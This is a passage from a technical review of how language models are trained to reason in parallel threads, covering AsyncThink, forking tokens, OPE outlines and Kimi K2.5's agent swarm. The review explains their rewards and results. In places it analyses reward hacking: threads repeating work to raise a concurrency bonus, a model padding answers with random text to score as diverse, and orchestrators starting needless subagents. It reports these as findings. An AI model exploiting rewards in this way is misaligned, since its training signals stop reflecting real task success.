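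This design avoids the coordination problem of identical threads. The organizer has the sub-query in its context, so it can leave that part of the search to the worker and explore other parts. After the Join, it can check what is still missing and fork again. But the protocol doesn't require a division of labor. Chi and colleagues point out that ordinary parallel sampling is a special case of the protocol, in which the organizer sends the original question to several workers.

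### Examples from GPT-4o

For the cold start, Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o look for fragments of reasoning that did not depend on one another. GPT-4o then wrote both the organizer's and the workers' text, and a rule-based filter removed examples with format errors.

When more than one worker was available, GPT-4o mostly either alternated Forks and Joins, so that only one worker ran at a time, or started all the workers and then joined them all. To add variety, the team drew random sequences of Forks and Joins and put one in GPT-4o's prompt. This varied the order of the actions, but GPT-4o still chose the content of each sub-query.

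Unlike APR's cold start, AsyncThink's taught the model almost nothing about solving the problems. Accuracy afterward was 0.0% on the puzzle and 3.6% on AMC23. The model therefore had much more left to learn from reinforcement learning than in APR, and the reward may have had more influence on the final division of work. However, the cold-start examples already contained tasks that GPT-4o had judged independent, so the model may have copied its style of sub-query from them.

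### The concurrency ratio

A trace with a format error, such as a Join for a worker that doesn't exist, receives a fixed penalty. The reward for any other trace is

$$R=R_A+\lambda R_\eta,\qquad R_\eta=\frac{\min(\eta/c,\ \tau)}{\tau},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t$$

Here R_A measures accuracy, T is the length of the critical path and a_t is the number of threads writing at step t, so η/c is the average share of the pool that is active. The threshold τ caps the bonus, and λ sets its weight. Chi and colleagues define a_t as the number of active workers, but their results are possible only if a_t includes the organizer. With a capacity of 2 there is one worker, so counting workers alone would cap the ratio at 50%, but they report 64.7%.

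Suppose the capacity is 2 and a trace runs as follows:

| Stage | Steps | Threads writing |
|---|---|---|
| Organizer plans and forks | 100 | 1 |
| Organizer and worker both search | 200 | 2 |
| Organizer waits for the worker | 100 | 1 |
| Organizer writes the answer | 100 | 1 |

The critical path is 500 steps and the threads write 700 tokens in total, so η is 700/500 = 1.4 and the ratio is 0.7. If the organizer had waited as soon as it forked and done its own search afterward, the critical path would have been 700 steps and the ratio would have been 0.5, or 1/c, the value when only one thread is active at a time.

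Duplicate work counts in full toward the ratio, as it does toward ThreadWeaver's speed bonus. An organizer that spent its 100 waiting steps repeating the worker's search would raise the ratio to 0.8. The cap limits the benefit, so with a threshold of 0.6, ratios of 0.7 and 0.8 earn the same bonus. Chi and colleagues added the cap because the model can usually raise its concurrency more easily than it can find correct answers.

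Xie and Lian argue that a bonus for parallelism should go only to correct answers, as in ThreadWeaver. AsyncThink gives the bonus to any trace without format errors, so when every rollout for a mathematics problem is wrong, the update favors well-formatted rollouts that kept more threads busy, up to the cap.

Chi and colleagues also tried an extra reward for Forks that follow a Join, hoping the organizer would build on earlier results. Training became unstable, and the organizer sometimes collapsed into nearly serial work, alternating Forks and Joins. In such a trace, every Fork after the first follows a Join, so the organizer can earn the reward without running two workers at once.

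### A reward for different solutions

The puzzle, multi-solution Countdown, is a harder version of the one used for APR. The model must reach a target in four different ways, each using three to six numbers from a given set. Two solutions count as different if they use different numbers or use some operation a different number of times, so reordering a sum doesn't produce a new solution. The accuracy reward is

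$$R_A=\frac{\min(n_c,4)}{4}$$

where n_c is the number of unique, correct solutions.

Suppose the organizer finds solutions A and B. If the worker finds C and D, the final answer can list all four solutions and receive a reward of 1. If the worker finds B and C, there are only three unique solutions and the reward is 0.75. If it finds the same two solutions as the organizer, the reward is 0.5. Overlap between the threads' results therefore lowers the reward unless the organizer finds the missing solutions through further searching. In single-answer mathematics, a worker that repeats a correct derivation does not lower the accuracy reward.

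The word "unique" in the definition is essential. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) covers models that write several answers in one output, and it removes duplicate answers before scoring. Otherwise, a reward that adds up the scores would count every copy of a correct answer.

There is some direct evidence that rewarding a set of answers increases variety. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports that models trained this way produced nearly twice as many unique answers per set as models trained to give one answer, and more correct answers. But the models trained on sets wrote their answers in sequence, so they could take earlier answers into account. AsyncThink's organizer and worker must avoid repeating each other's solutions without reading each other's text.

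General bonuses for diversity are easier to exploit than the reward in multi-solution Countdown, which counts only correct and distinct expressions, so random text adds nothing to it. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025), a model trained on grade-school mathematics learned to make its responses more diverse by adding random text after the correct answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) multiplies a diversity score by a quality score, so a different but worthless response earns nothing. A model could still pad a correct answer if the quality score checks only that answer.

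The incentive applies only to the solutions in the final answer, so two threads can try the same dead ends without a direct penalty. It also disappears once one thread finds four solutions by itself.

### Concurrency without a concurrency reward

Chi and colleagues removed parts of the training to measure their effects. In the table, concurrency is the ratio η/c, which would be 50% on Countdown and 25% on AMC23 if the work were fully serial.

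| Training | Countdown accuracy | Countdown concurrency | Countdown critical path | AMC23 accuracy | AMC23 concurrency | AMC23 critical path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start only | 0.0% | 49.2% | 1,988 | 3.6% | 33.3% | 1,397 |
| Cold start and RL, no concurrency reward | 85.3% | 61.3% | 6,251 | 71.3% | 26.1% | 1,933 |
| Full training | 89.0% | 64.7% | 4,525 | 73.3% | 44.8% | 1,460 |
| RL without the cold start | 64.8% | 50.0% | 3,434 | 54.9% | 25.0% | 1,008 |

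Without the concurrency reward, reinforcement learning raised concurrency on Countdown from 49.2% to 61.3% but lowered it on AMC23 from 33.3% to 26.1%, barely above the serial level. This fits the difference between the two rewards, and the drop on mathematics resembles Parallel-R1's under an accuracy-only reward.

Rough estimates of the total tokens written, found by multiplying the concurrency ratio by the capacity and the critical path, support the same conclusion. On Countdown, adding the concurrency reward cut the total from about 7,700 tokens to 5,900. On AMC23, it raised the total from about 2,000 to 2,600 while shortening the critical path by about 470. The model therefore became faster on both, but on mathematics it wrote more text to do so, some of which may be repeated work.

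The two tasks also differ in pool capacity and token limits, and either difference could explain part of the contrast. A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same Countdown problems with the same settings, one to find a single solution and the other to find four.

Without the cold start, the model still learned to use Forks, but its concurrency stayed at 1/c even though the reward included the concurrency bonus. It apparently used workers one at a time, waiting for each result. If no rollout in a group runs two threads at once, the bonus gives GRPO nothing to learn from. The cold start supplied examples of overlapping threads, which reinforcement learning could then make more common.

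### Why a vote is a weak baseline on Countdown

AsyncThink found all four solutions on 89.0% of the Countdown problems, while the two baselines scored 68.6% and 70.5%. All three used the same 4-billion-parameter base model, Qwen3-4B. One baseline was a serial model trained by reinforcement learning, and the other sampled two traces from that model and kept the four most frequent solutions out of about eight.

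Voting favors solutions that both traces found, but this task rewards finding several distinct solutions. Suppose one trace lists correct solutions A, B and C and an incorrect X, and the other lists A, B, a correct D and an incorrect Y. A and B get two votes each, and the other four get one each. If the tie is broken at random, C and D fill the two remaining places only one time in six. A program that evaluated the expressions and pooled the correct ones would return A, B, C and D every time.

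Pooling the solutions from two serial traces could close most of the gap. Suppose each trace finds all four solutions 68.6% of the time, the lower of the two baseline scores. If the traces failed independently, at least one would succeed on 1 − 0.314² = 90% of problems, slightly more than AsyncThink did, and pooling could also complete some sets that each trace found only in part. The true figure is probably lower because repeated searches tend to fail on the same problems, as they did in APR's experiments. AsyncThink's organizer reads the worker's expressions before it writes the final answer, so it already does a form of pooling. Part of AsyncThink's lead of at least 18 points may come from this pooling, and a baseline that pools and checks solutions would show how much comes from dividing the search.

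### Mathematics on a short budget

On AIME24, AsyncThink scored 38.7% with an average critical path of 1,468 tokens. A vote over four serial traces had the same accuracy with a critical path of 2,048 tokens. The 28% reduction in the abstract is the difference between these two lengths. On AMC23, AsyncThink scored 73.3% and the vote scored 72.8%.

The comparison applies to very short reasoning. Both the serial model and the voting baseline averaged exactly 2,048 tokens on AIME24, which was their limit, so the limit probably cut many of their traces short. ThreadWeaver's serial baseline, a model twice the size, wrote more than nine times as much on this benchmark and solved about twice as many problems. AsyncThink's workers could write up to 512 tokens each, and the organizer got a new 512-token allowance after every Join.

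Even so, by the estimate above, AsyncThink wrote only about 2,600 tokens per AMC23 problem, while four voting traces wrote about 8,000. Its workers therefore repeated much less text than four full attempts would, although three short attempts at the whole problem would also save tokens.

Chi and colleagues also tested the Countdown-trained models on 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. AsyncThink solved 89.4%, compared with 84.2% for parallel sampling and 65.7% for a single serial trace. Its critical path was 2,853 tokens, compared with 3,695 for parallel sampling. They conclude that the model had learned a general skill of organizing its reasoning.

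Much of AsyncThink's gain over a single trace might come from a second attempt at the whole puzzle. Parallel sampling alone added 18.5 points, even though voting normally can't identify the right answer when two traces disagree. Perhaps many traces ended without a usable answer, so the other trace's answer was used. AsyncThink could benefit in the same way if a worker tried the whole grid, but the paper includes no Sudoku trace that would show what the workers did.

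### What the sub-queries name

In the printed Countdown trace, the target is 888. The organizer assigns a worker to explore "multiplication-based" combinations and continues with other combinations itself. After the first Join, it checks how many solutions are missing, sends another sub-query, and finishes with four valid expressions.

The sub-query covers nearly all of the search, although it sounds like one region of it. The dataset draws its numbers from 1 to 100 without repeats, and the six largest add up to only 585. Every solution for 888 therefore needs a multiplication, unless it divides by a number smaller than 1. The organizer's "other combinations" must also include multiplication to reach 888. If the set contained 6, 9 and 98, for example, either thread could find the solution 9 × 98 + 6. The two threads may still have searched different products, but the sub-query does not specify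 which products each should search.

In the mathematics trace, the third of three workers gets the sub-query "assume the regular tetrahedron edge length can be set for simplicity". Choosing a length gives the other workers nothing to build on. Random Math's *problem 12* is a similar question, about the angle CMD in a regular tetrahedron ABCD where M is the midpoint of AB. Its solution begins by setting the edge length to 2. The lines CM and DM then have length √3, and the cosine of the angle is 1/3. An edge length of 6 would triple every length and leave the cosine unchanged.

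According to the caption of the AsyncThink trace, all three workers used different geometric formulations and reached cos θ = 1/3. The third worker therefore did much more than its sub-query specified, and each worker found the answer the organizer needed. The three solutions are at best alternatives, and if the formulations differ only in edge length or notation, they are redundant samples.

The division of work is cleaner in a third trace, on a type of problem absent from training. The task is to find the smallest set of nodes that touches every edge of a graph, given that node 0 is in the set. The edges are 0–2, 2–4, 3–4 and 1–4. A worker explores sets that include node 4 and returns {0, 4}. The organizer examines sets without node 4 and finds that they need nodes 0, 1, 2 and 3. The two cases cover every possibility, and each thread keeps to its own. Comparing them proves that {0, 4} is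 the smallest set. A shorter proof is that the only smaller set allowed is {0}, which leaves three edges untouched.

In the remaining trace, the organizer must identify the parents of plants that come in nine heights. A worker explores a cross involving two genes while the organizer considers crosses with more. If each gene variant adds the same amount to a plant's height, two genes can produce only five heights and four genes produce nine. The worker's cross fails, and the organizer reaches the four-gene answer itself.

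AsyncThink uses the same Fork tag for all of these tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues' model labels each thread as a subtask or a trial. Gemini 3 Flash wrote some of the trial goals in their training data, for extra attempts that another model had already sampled. Because these goals were written after the attempts, they aren't evidence that a model can state a goal first and then keep to it.

Chi and colleagues chose their four traces as illustrations, so the traces cannot establish how often sub-queries name separate pieces of work or how often workers keep to the work assigned. For Countdown, a program could count the overlap between workers, as it could for APR. For mathematics, researchers would have to change the sub-query and check whether the worker's behavior changed with it.

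## Forking tokens and outlines: assigning the threads in advance

AsyncThink's organizer writes a task for each thread while the work is under way. Two other methods make all the assignments before any thread starts. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (Jia, Wang and Kasiviswanathan, 2025) begins each thread with a numbered tag that has no stated meaning. The tags produce consistent differences between threads, but nobody has established what most of them stand for. *OPE*, from February 2026, gives each thread a written outline that is easy to read, but the paper doesn't measure whether the threads follow their outlines. In both methods every thread attempts the whole problem, so at best the threads try alternative approaches to it.

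### Matching tags to traces

A *global forking token* is a tag such as "think 3" at the start of a thread's reasoning. Unlike AsyncThink's Fork, it doesn't start a thread. Software outside the model starts six threads and gives each one a different tag. The model must have learned to reason differently after each tag.

Jia and colleagues teach this with *set supervised fine-tuning* (SSFT). Each training question comes with several example traces. For every tag i and trace j, the method computes a loss ℓ(i, j), the average negative log-probability of the trace's tokens after that tag. A lower loss means that the model already predicts the trace better. The method then assigns the M traces to tags so that the total loss is as low as possible and no tag is used twice:

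$$\hat\sigma=\arg\min_{\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\ell(\sigma(j),j)$$

Here σ(j) is the tag for trace j. An invented example has three tags and two traces, one written like a formal proof and the other like rough notes:

| Loss | Formal trace | Rough trace |
|---|---|---|
| Tag 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Tag 2 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Tag 3 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Both traces fit tag 1 best, but only one can be assigned to it. If the formal trace gets tag 1, the lowest possible total loss is 0.50 + 0.72 = 1.22. If the rough trace gets tag 1 and the formal trace gets tag 2, the total is 1.14, the lowest of the six possibilities. The model then trains on those two pairs. This lowers their losses, so similar traces for the next question will probably be assigned to the same tags. The first matches are nearly arbitrary, but training reinforces any small difference that appears.

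The matching matters because different tags alone don't make threads differ. *ParaThinker* also begins each path with its own marker, but assigns markers to example traces at random. When Jia and colleagues tried random assignment, the choice of tag had almost no effect, and accuracy on AIME24 was near 61% after every tag.

### Better votes, with length as the main sign of difference

The main model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, used six tags and was trained on 1,000 questions with four traces each. The traces came from DeepSeek-R1, Gemini, Claude and GPT-OSS-120B. The first three rows of the table compare ways of training on these traces, and the last row adds a short stage of reinforcement learning.

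| Training | AIME24, single answer | AIME24, vote of six | AIME25, single answer | AIME25, vote of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.2% | 73.9% | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Random matching | 61.8% | 73.0% | 55.1% | 67.6% |
| Lowest-loss matching (SSFT) | 64.1% | 75.5% | 58.1% | 73.9% |
| SSFT, then reinforcement learning | 64.2% | 76.7% | 58.8% | 78.5% |

With a vote over six answers, SSFT beat random matching by 6.4 points on AIME25, or about two of the 30 problems. On the easier MATH-500, the gap was less than a point. For single answers, Jia and colleagues used the tag that had matched the widest range of traces, so the single-answer column partly reflects the choice of a strong tag.

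The paper's main evidence of diversity is that each tag had its own distribution of reasoning lengths after SSFT, with a similar pattern on AIME24 and AIME25. Tags 5 and 6 gave shorter and less accurate reasoning. The SSFT model was also more likely than the ordinary model to produce at least one right answer at nearly every number of attempts. On AIME25 the ordinary model could match it only with more attempts and a higher temperature, and the higher temperature lowered its single-answer accuracy.

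These results show that the tags change the model's behavior on new problems. They are weaker evidence that the tags make the model use different methods, since it can write the same derivation briefly or at length.

### Reinforcement learning on the choice of tag

The later stage, Global Forking Policy Optimization (GFPO), trains the model to pick a tag for each question. It scores full answers as GRPO does, but updates the model only on the few tokens that make up the tag. The stage lasted ten steps and used 1,280 questions.

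Single-answer accuracy hardly changed on the two AIME sets but rose from 38.9% to 42.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. On AIME25, accuracy with a vote of six rose by 4.5 points. Better tag choices can't explain this gain, because the vote uses every tag once regardless of which tags the model tends to choose. With 32 votes, the AIME25 score fell from 86.7% to 83.3%, a difference of one problem.

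The division among threads therefore came from supervised training, and reinforcement learning only selected from it. It is unknown whether the modes would persist under ordinary reinforcement learning on whole traces, because Jia and colleagues report such training only for the model without SSFT. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan trained a similar model with prefixes in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), but left reinforcement learning on it for later. They believe reinforcement learning would need an extra reward for following the prefix.

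Shah, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UpSkill*, did use such a reward. Their model receives a prefix such as "Strategy 2", and a response y to question x earns more when its own prefix z makes it more probable than the N prefixes do on average:

$$r=\sum_t\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

With two prefixes, a word that has probability 0.8 after its own prefix and 0.2 after the other adds log(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47, while a word equally likely after both adds nothing. Like Qian and colleagues' bonus for different first words, this can reward different phrasing as much as a different method.

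In a toy arithmetic task with five prefixes, the model came to favor different operators under different prefixes. At least one of five attempts succeeded 89.7% of the time with the reward and 79.3% without it, but single-attempt accuracy was 39.0% with the reward and 79.3% without it. On grade-school word problems, Shah and colleagues report gains with five attempts for two models and a loss for a third, which had already been trained heavily for reasoning. UpSkill is therefore closer than SSFT to learning a division of labor from reward, but as in SSFT, its threads are separate attempts that are never joined.

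### What a tag stands for

To find out what each tag represented, Jia and colleagues trained a model on traces from the same four sources for every question: R1, Gemini, and GPT-OSS at high and medium effort. They did not give the model the source of any trace. With four tags, tag 1 came to match R1, tag 2 matched Gemini, tag 3 matched both kinds of GPT-OSS trace, and tag 4 matched medium-effort GPT-OSS. With six tags, there are 360 ways to assign four traces, but only six of these assignments were still in use late in training. Random matching produced no such preference.

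So one tag can be described briefly as "reasons like R1". That description is based on how well the tag fitted training traces, and Jia and colleagues don't test whether a reader could recognize R1's style in the model's answers to new problems. The tags in their main model are harder to label because its four traces came from a changing mix of sources.

They also describe the main model's tags on one AIME problem, which asks for the sum of the heights at which a parabola crosses a sawtooth wave. They label tag 2 as a reduction to the nearest multiple of 4. Tag 3 has "paper-style sections", tag 4 has the problem framed as a system of equations, and tag 6 has "stream-of-consciousness scratchwork".

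Three of these four labels describe presentation more than mathematics. The natural solution treats rising and falling stretches of the wave separately. Each complete rising stretch contributes 1/34 to the sum, each complete falling stretch contributes −1/34, and the last falling stretch contributes a single crossing. The excerpts for all four tags reach the same last crossing, (−1 + 5√185)/68, and the notes on tag 4 mention "the same two-case algebra". On this problem the threads look like nearly redundant samples written in different styles, although Jia and colleagues chose it from problems that every tag had solved, where differences in method may matter least.

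Labeling a forking token after reading one answer doesn't show that the token means the same thing on other problems. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable test, which uses tasks where a program can identify the strategy in each trace and checks whether a learned value corresponds to the same strategy across problems. Nobody appears to have run this test on forking tokens.

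A division can be useful even if its groups have no names. Wu and colleagues grouped training traces by the changes each trace would make to the model's weights. On traces from two known teachers, this method identified the teacher with an F1 score (a combined measure of false matches and misses) of 98.7%. They then grouped a large mathematics dataset with no known modes and gave each group a prefix. This improved the chance of success over repeated attempts by up to 10%, although they did not say what the groups were.

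The forking tokens are the clearest candidate so far for an opaque partition, but they don't yet qualify. Their threads differ consistently, at least in length. But Jia and colleagues don't report how the vote changes when one tag is left out, so it's unclear whether each thread matters. The tags can also already be partly described by length and by teacher. The remaining differences may have no short description, or researchers may not have looked for one.

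### Why more paths may add little

*OPE* (Outline-Guided Path Exploration) starts from the argument that independently sampled paths soon stop adding information. It writes the information that N paths give about the right answer Y to a question Q as a sum:

$$I(P_1,\dots,P_N;Y\mid Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}I(P_i;Y\mid P_1,\dots,P_{i-1},Q)$$

Each term measures how much path i reduces uncertainty about the answer for a reader who has already seen the earlier paths. Suppose the reader starts out thinking 10 and 12 are equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty, and each path is right 80% of the time. The first path removes 0.28 bits. A second path with independent errors removes another 0.18 bits, while a copy of the first removes none.

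The formula assumes a reader who is unsure of the answer, Y, but the paper treats Y as fixed once the question is given. That leaves no uncertainty to remove, so every term is zero. The argument gives a reasonable intuition about redundancy, but it doesn't prove that outlines will help.

The experiment behind it can also be read another way. With 256 paths per problem on HMMT-25, a hard mathematics competition, the accuracy of a majority vote stopped rising after about 20 paths, while the chance that at least one path was right kept rising. But a vote levels off even when paths are independent. If 10% of paths give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong one, adding paths makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer, even though at least one of 20 paths is right 88% of the time. In the experiment, later paths were still finding new right answers, but the majority vote did not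 select them.

### Four outlines, then four paths

The model first writes a short analysis of the problem and four outlines. It writes the outlines in sequence, so it can make the fourth differ from the first three. Each path then receives the question, one outline and its number.

For the cold start, a larger model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote outlines and paths for 5,400 fairly easy questions. Two kinds of reinforcement learning then alternated on Qwen3-8B-Base:

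- In outline planning, the model samples four paths from each outline. The reward for a set of four outlines is the average accuracy of the 16 paths.
- In path reasoning, the outlines stay fixed, and each path gets an outcome reward for its own answer.

The two stages lasted 70 and 65 steps and each ran twice, for a total of 270 steps. The baseline, which trained with GRPO on paths without outlines, also ran for 270 steps. But planning steps take a lot of compute. If each of the eight rollouts is a full set of outlines, one question needs 128 paths, compared with eight in the baseline.

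Neither reward includes a term for differences between outlines. Suppose one strategy solves 60% of problems and another solves the remaining 40%, and the model can't tell in advance which one a problem needs. Two outlines that use the first strategy average 0.6. One outline for each strategy averages 0.5, although one of the two paths is always right. The planning reward therefore favors repeating the better strategy, while a reward for at least one right path would favor the mixed pair. In OPE, any pressure toward different outlines has to come from the cold start and the prompt's instruction to produce "distinct and diverse outlines".

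### Most of the gain is in single paths

| Average over six benchmarks, after reinforcement learning | Independent paths | OPE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path at random | 35.5% | 38.5% | +2.9 |
| Majority vote of four | 36.6% | 40.5% | +3.9 |
| At least one of four right | 47.2% | 50.6% | +3.4 |
| Summary by a separate model | 48.8% | 50.8% | +2.0 |

Most of the improvement came from individual paths becoming more accurate, perhaps because a plan helps the model or because the planning stage supplied extra training. The chance of at least one right answer rose only about half a point more than single-path accuracy. It should have risen much more if the outlines worked mainly by making the paths more varied. The accuracy of the vote rose about a point more than single-path accuracy.

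The gains also vary by benchmark. On BeyondAIME, the share of problems with at least one correct path rose from 15.2% to 20.4%. On AIME25, OPE was behind on three of the four measures, including the vote (22.8% against 24.6%).

The summary row is weaker evidence about the paths, because a separate model, Qwen3-8B, read all four and was free to solve the problem again. Its score was higher than the share of problems with at least one correct path, so it must have solved some problems itself.

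As direct evidence of diversity, *OPE* reports 27.6 different final answers per question over 256 samples, against 23.5 for the baseline. Each question has one right answer, so the additional answers are wrong. Scattered errors can still help a vote, but different mistakes within one method can produce them as easily as different methods can.

Four different methods may not be available. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 217 families of human strategies for 80 competition problems, an average of 2.7 per problem. Four frontier models solved 95–100% of the problems, but when asked for several strategies, they found substantially fewer than the human set contained.

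### Paths that announce an outline

OPE prompts each path to follow its outline "without deviation". The paper doesn't report how often the paths comply, and its one printed example gives reason to doubt that they do.

The problem is to find the sum of all divisors of 9! that end in 1. Since 9! = 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7, a divisor ending in 1 can have only 3 and 7 as prime factors. That leaves ten candidates, of which 1, 21 and 81 end in 1, so the sum is 103.

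The four outlines are prime factorization, a filter on last digits, pairs of divisors whose product is 9!, and a count based on exponents. The first, second and fourth are closer to steps of one solution than to separate strategies. The third path starts with a statement that it must use divisor pairs, but the printed end of its work tests combinations of exponents one at a time. The first three paths return 82, 106 and 22. Only the fourth returns 103, and it goes beyond its outline, which mentions only counting the divisors.

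*Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this kind of compliance by asking models to use named strategies on logic puzzles. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, followed one strategy in 81% of responses when instructed to, compared with 12% without the instruction, and another in 55%, compared with 17%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the same two instructions in 78% and 32% of responses. A written instruction can have a large effect and still fail in many cases.

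*RLAD* (2025) includes a control that would suit OPE. A judge checked whether solutions followed the written guidance they had received, and also whether they followed guidance meant for a different solution. Without the second check, a judge could credit every path in the 9! example with using prime factorization. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) is stricter, counting a strategy only if it contributes substantively to a valid solution, so a path that announces divisor pairs and then lists exponents would fail.

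### A number or a sentence

An outline makes a claim about one thread on one problem, and a reader can check it by reading that thread alone. A tag is only a number, so to find out what tag 3 does, someone would have to compare its answers with those of other tags over many problems. But the tags are the same on every question, so a description of tag 3 that held up on new problems would apply to all of them, while each new outline has to be checked separately.

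Tags also add less overhead than outlines. SSFT took 6.5 hours of training, compared with 6.1 for ordinary fine-tuning, and a tag adds almost nothing to the critical path. In OPE, the model must finish writing its outlines before any path can start. After the cold start, OPE's single-path accuracy was 27.6%, below the baseline's 30.3%, and it surpassed the baseline only after reinforcement learning.

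A poor outline can also do harm. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a programming agent and found that a poor plan lowered performance more than having no plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations.

A written outline, unlike a bare number, can also suggest that two paths used different methods when they didn't. If the third path in the 9! example had returned 103, someone who read only the outlines would have taken it as independent confirmation, even though both paths had worked through the same exponents.

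## Kimi K2.5 and agent swarms: dividing work that leaves a record

The threads in the previous systems only write text, so finding out what a thread did requires interpreting that text. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, directs threads called *subagents* that also search the web, run code and save files. A program can compare the queries, page visits and files across subagents. The paper *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to direct a group of subagents, called an agent swarm. The swarm fills large tables of facts several times faster than a single agent, which suggests that its subagents collect different things. But Moonshot has not published the comparisons that would show how much of this division came from the reward.

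### Training only the orchestrator

The parent thread, or orchestrator, can search, browse and run code itself. It delegates with two tools. One creates a subagent with a name and a role description, and the other sends a subagent a written task. The subagent returns a single message when it finishes. This resembles AsyncThink's protocol, but a K2.5 subagent can do far more work, making up to 100 tool calls on some benchmarks.

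Moonshot's training method, parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL), updates only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed, earlier checkpoints of the model, and the training program treats their messages as observations, much like the text of a web page.

An invented example shows why this helps with credit assignment. Suppose the orchestrator writes 2,000 tokens and 20 subagents write 10,000 tokens each. If all of them trained on one shared reward, 99% of the tokens that received the advantage would belong to subagents. One subagent that returned a wrong date could spoil the answer, and training would then penalize the sound searches of the other 19. With fixed subagents, the update applies only to the orchestrator's 2,000 tokens. Fixed subagents also keep the orchestrator's environment stable, because the same assignment leads to the same range of results throughout a stage of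 training. (Moonshot starts with small subagents to save compute and switches to larger ones later.)

Part of the problem remains, because an unlucky subagent still lowers the reward for a well-planned run. All 20 assignments also receive the same advantage, whether or not each was useful.

Because the subagents' weights are fixed, they also can't learn a convention among themselves for dividing the work. If they run on the same checkpoint, any consistent difference between them has to come from the names, roles and tasks that the orchestrator writes. This makes a division of labor that readers can't interpret less likely than with the forking tokens of Jia and colleagues, though the orchestrator could still learn phrasings whose effects a reader would not predict. Moonshot prints a word cloud of the subagents' names as evidence of their variety, but the names show only the roles that the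 orchestrator assigned.

### Two ways to delegate badly

The PARL reward has three terms:

$$r_{\text{PARL}}=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here r_perf measures the quality of the final result, r_parallel rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and r_finish is the rate at which subagents complete their subtasks. Moonshot reduces the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so that by the end the reward depends only on the quality of the final result.

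The parallelism term is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator does everything itself. An orchestrator that rarely delegates produces few examples from which it could learn to delegate well. Parallel-R1 drifted in a similar direction when it was rewarded only for accuracy.

Rewarding the use of subagents can encourage the opposite failure, *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator starts many subagents without dividing the task meaningfully. Moonshot added the finish term to prevent this. The term should discourage subtasks that are impossible or left unfinished, but a finished subtask may still be unnecessary.

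Suppose the task is to find the founding years of 40 companies, and the finish rate is the share of assigned subtasks that subagents complete. (Moonshot gives no formula for it.) The orchestrator could use four subagents in several ways:

| Assignment | Subtasks finished | Finish rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different companies each, and one subagent gives up | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| The same ten companies for all four | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |
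| Count the companies on the list, while the orchestrator looks up the years | 4 of 4 | 1.00 |

The only arrangement that really divides the work has the lowest finish rate. The performance term penalizes the second arrangement, whose answer is missing 30 years, but not the third, in which the orchestrator finds every year itself and the subagents contribute nothing. Once the extra weights reach zero, training no longer rewards such subagents, but it does little to remove them.

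The size of the extra reward terms matters less in PARL than in Parallel-R1, because PARL subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. A small bonus therefore stays small even when every rollout gets the task right.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits how long a run may take, measured in *critical steps*. A run consists of stages. In each one, the orchestrator either uses a tool or starts a group of subagents and waits for the slowest of them:

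$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Bigr)$$

S_main is the number of steps that the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,i is the number that subagent i takes. A search for the founding years might run as follows:

| Stage | Orchestrator's steps | Subagents' steps | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the list of companies | 1 | none | 1 |
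| Three subagents look up the years | 1 | 8, 10 and 30 | 31 |
| Two subagents fill the gaps | 1 | 6 and 9 | 10 |
| Check the table with code | 1 | none | 1 |

The run takes 67 total steps and 43 critical steps. If two subagents share the 30-step job equally, the critical steps fall to 28. If the orchestrator instead adds a copy of the 10-step subagent, the total rises to 77, but the critical steps stay at 43. Moonshot notes that extra subagents bring little benefit under this measure unless they shorten the longest branch. Duplicate subagents also add no critical steps, so the measure neither rewards duplication, as ThreadWeaver's speed bonus can, nor discourages it.

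Each run has a limit on critical steps, so a run already within the limit gains nothing by getting shorter. The pressure toward subagents of equal length should therefore be strongest on tasks that barely fit within the limit.

Moonshot built its training tasks so that a single agent would struggle to finish them within the limit. The tasks include broad searches over many independent sources, searches that follow several lines of reasoning, analysis of long documents and bulk downloads. The prompts don't instruct the model to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the amount of parallel work rose together.

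This helps explain why K2.5 moved toward parallel work while Parallel-R1 moved away from it. A serial answer could earn the full reward in Parallel-R1, but a serial run on K2.5's tasks tends to run out of steps. Because those tasks were designed to need delegation, they provide little evidence that the orchestrator also learned when not to delegate.

### Gains from context and from speed

Moonshot compared the swarm with K2.5 working as a single agent on three benchmarks. In BrowseComp, the model has to find facts that are hard to locate on the web. In WideSearch, it has to compile large tables, which are scored by *item F1*, a combination of the share of reported entries that are right and the share of required entries that the model found. Moonshot built the third benchmark itself, with tasks that suit parallel work.

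| Benchmark | Single agent | Swarm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% | +17.8 |
| BrowseComp, single agent with context management | 74.9% | 78.4% | +3.5 |
| WideSearch (item F1) | 72.7% | 79.0% | +6.3 |
| In-house Swarm Bench | 41.6% | 58.3% | +16.7 |

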